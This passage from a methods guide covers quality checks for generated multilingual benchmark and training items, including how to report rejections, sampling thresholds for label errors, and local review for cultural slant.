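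Teams should report why items were rejected as well as how many. If native speakers discard 600 of 2,100 norms, the rejected norms may be repetitive, which a better prompt might fix, or nonsensical, which suggests that the generator has too little information about the culture. Whether to publish the items is harder to decide, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data. The Portuguese questions are available only on request. A team can do the same and still publish its prompt, seeds and counts, with a small sample of items.

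### Different thresholds for testing and training

People can check every item in a small test set. If three people each spend a minute on each of 500 items, they need 25 hours in total. The sample of 300 is then only used to decide whether the set is worth that effort, and no item with a known wrong label should remain after the full check. If the 17 items in 300 with invalid options stayed in, a model that knew every answer could lose more than five points, and a two-point gap between two models would not show which is better. Typing mistakes matter less. Models' scores changed little when Putri and colleagues corrected the errors in their sample of GPT-4 Turbo's questions.

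Training sets are usually too large to check in full, so the decision to use one has to be based on a sample. One sensible limit is that fewer than 2% of labels may be false. A sample of 300 supports that conclusion only if it contains at most one false label, because with two the true rate could easily be above 2%. Language errors need a stricter limit in training data than in test data, since a model can answer a badly spelled question correctly but will learn to write the way its training examples do. The Sundanese items, for example, have answer options in the wrong language, which would need correcting before training.

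Generated training items should not fail the local-question test for framing more often than questions written by local people do. The team should also train a small model on the data and have local people compare the answers it gives to everyday questions before and after training. This can reveal a slant that no single item shows.
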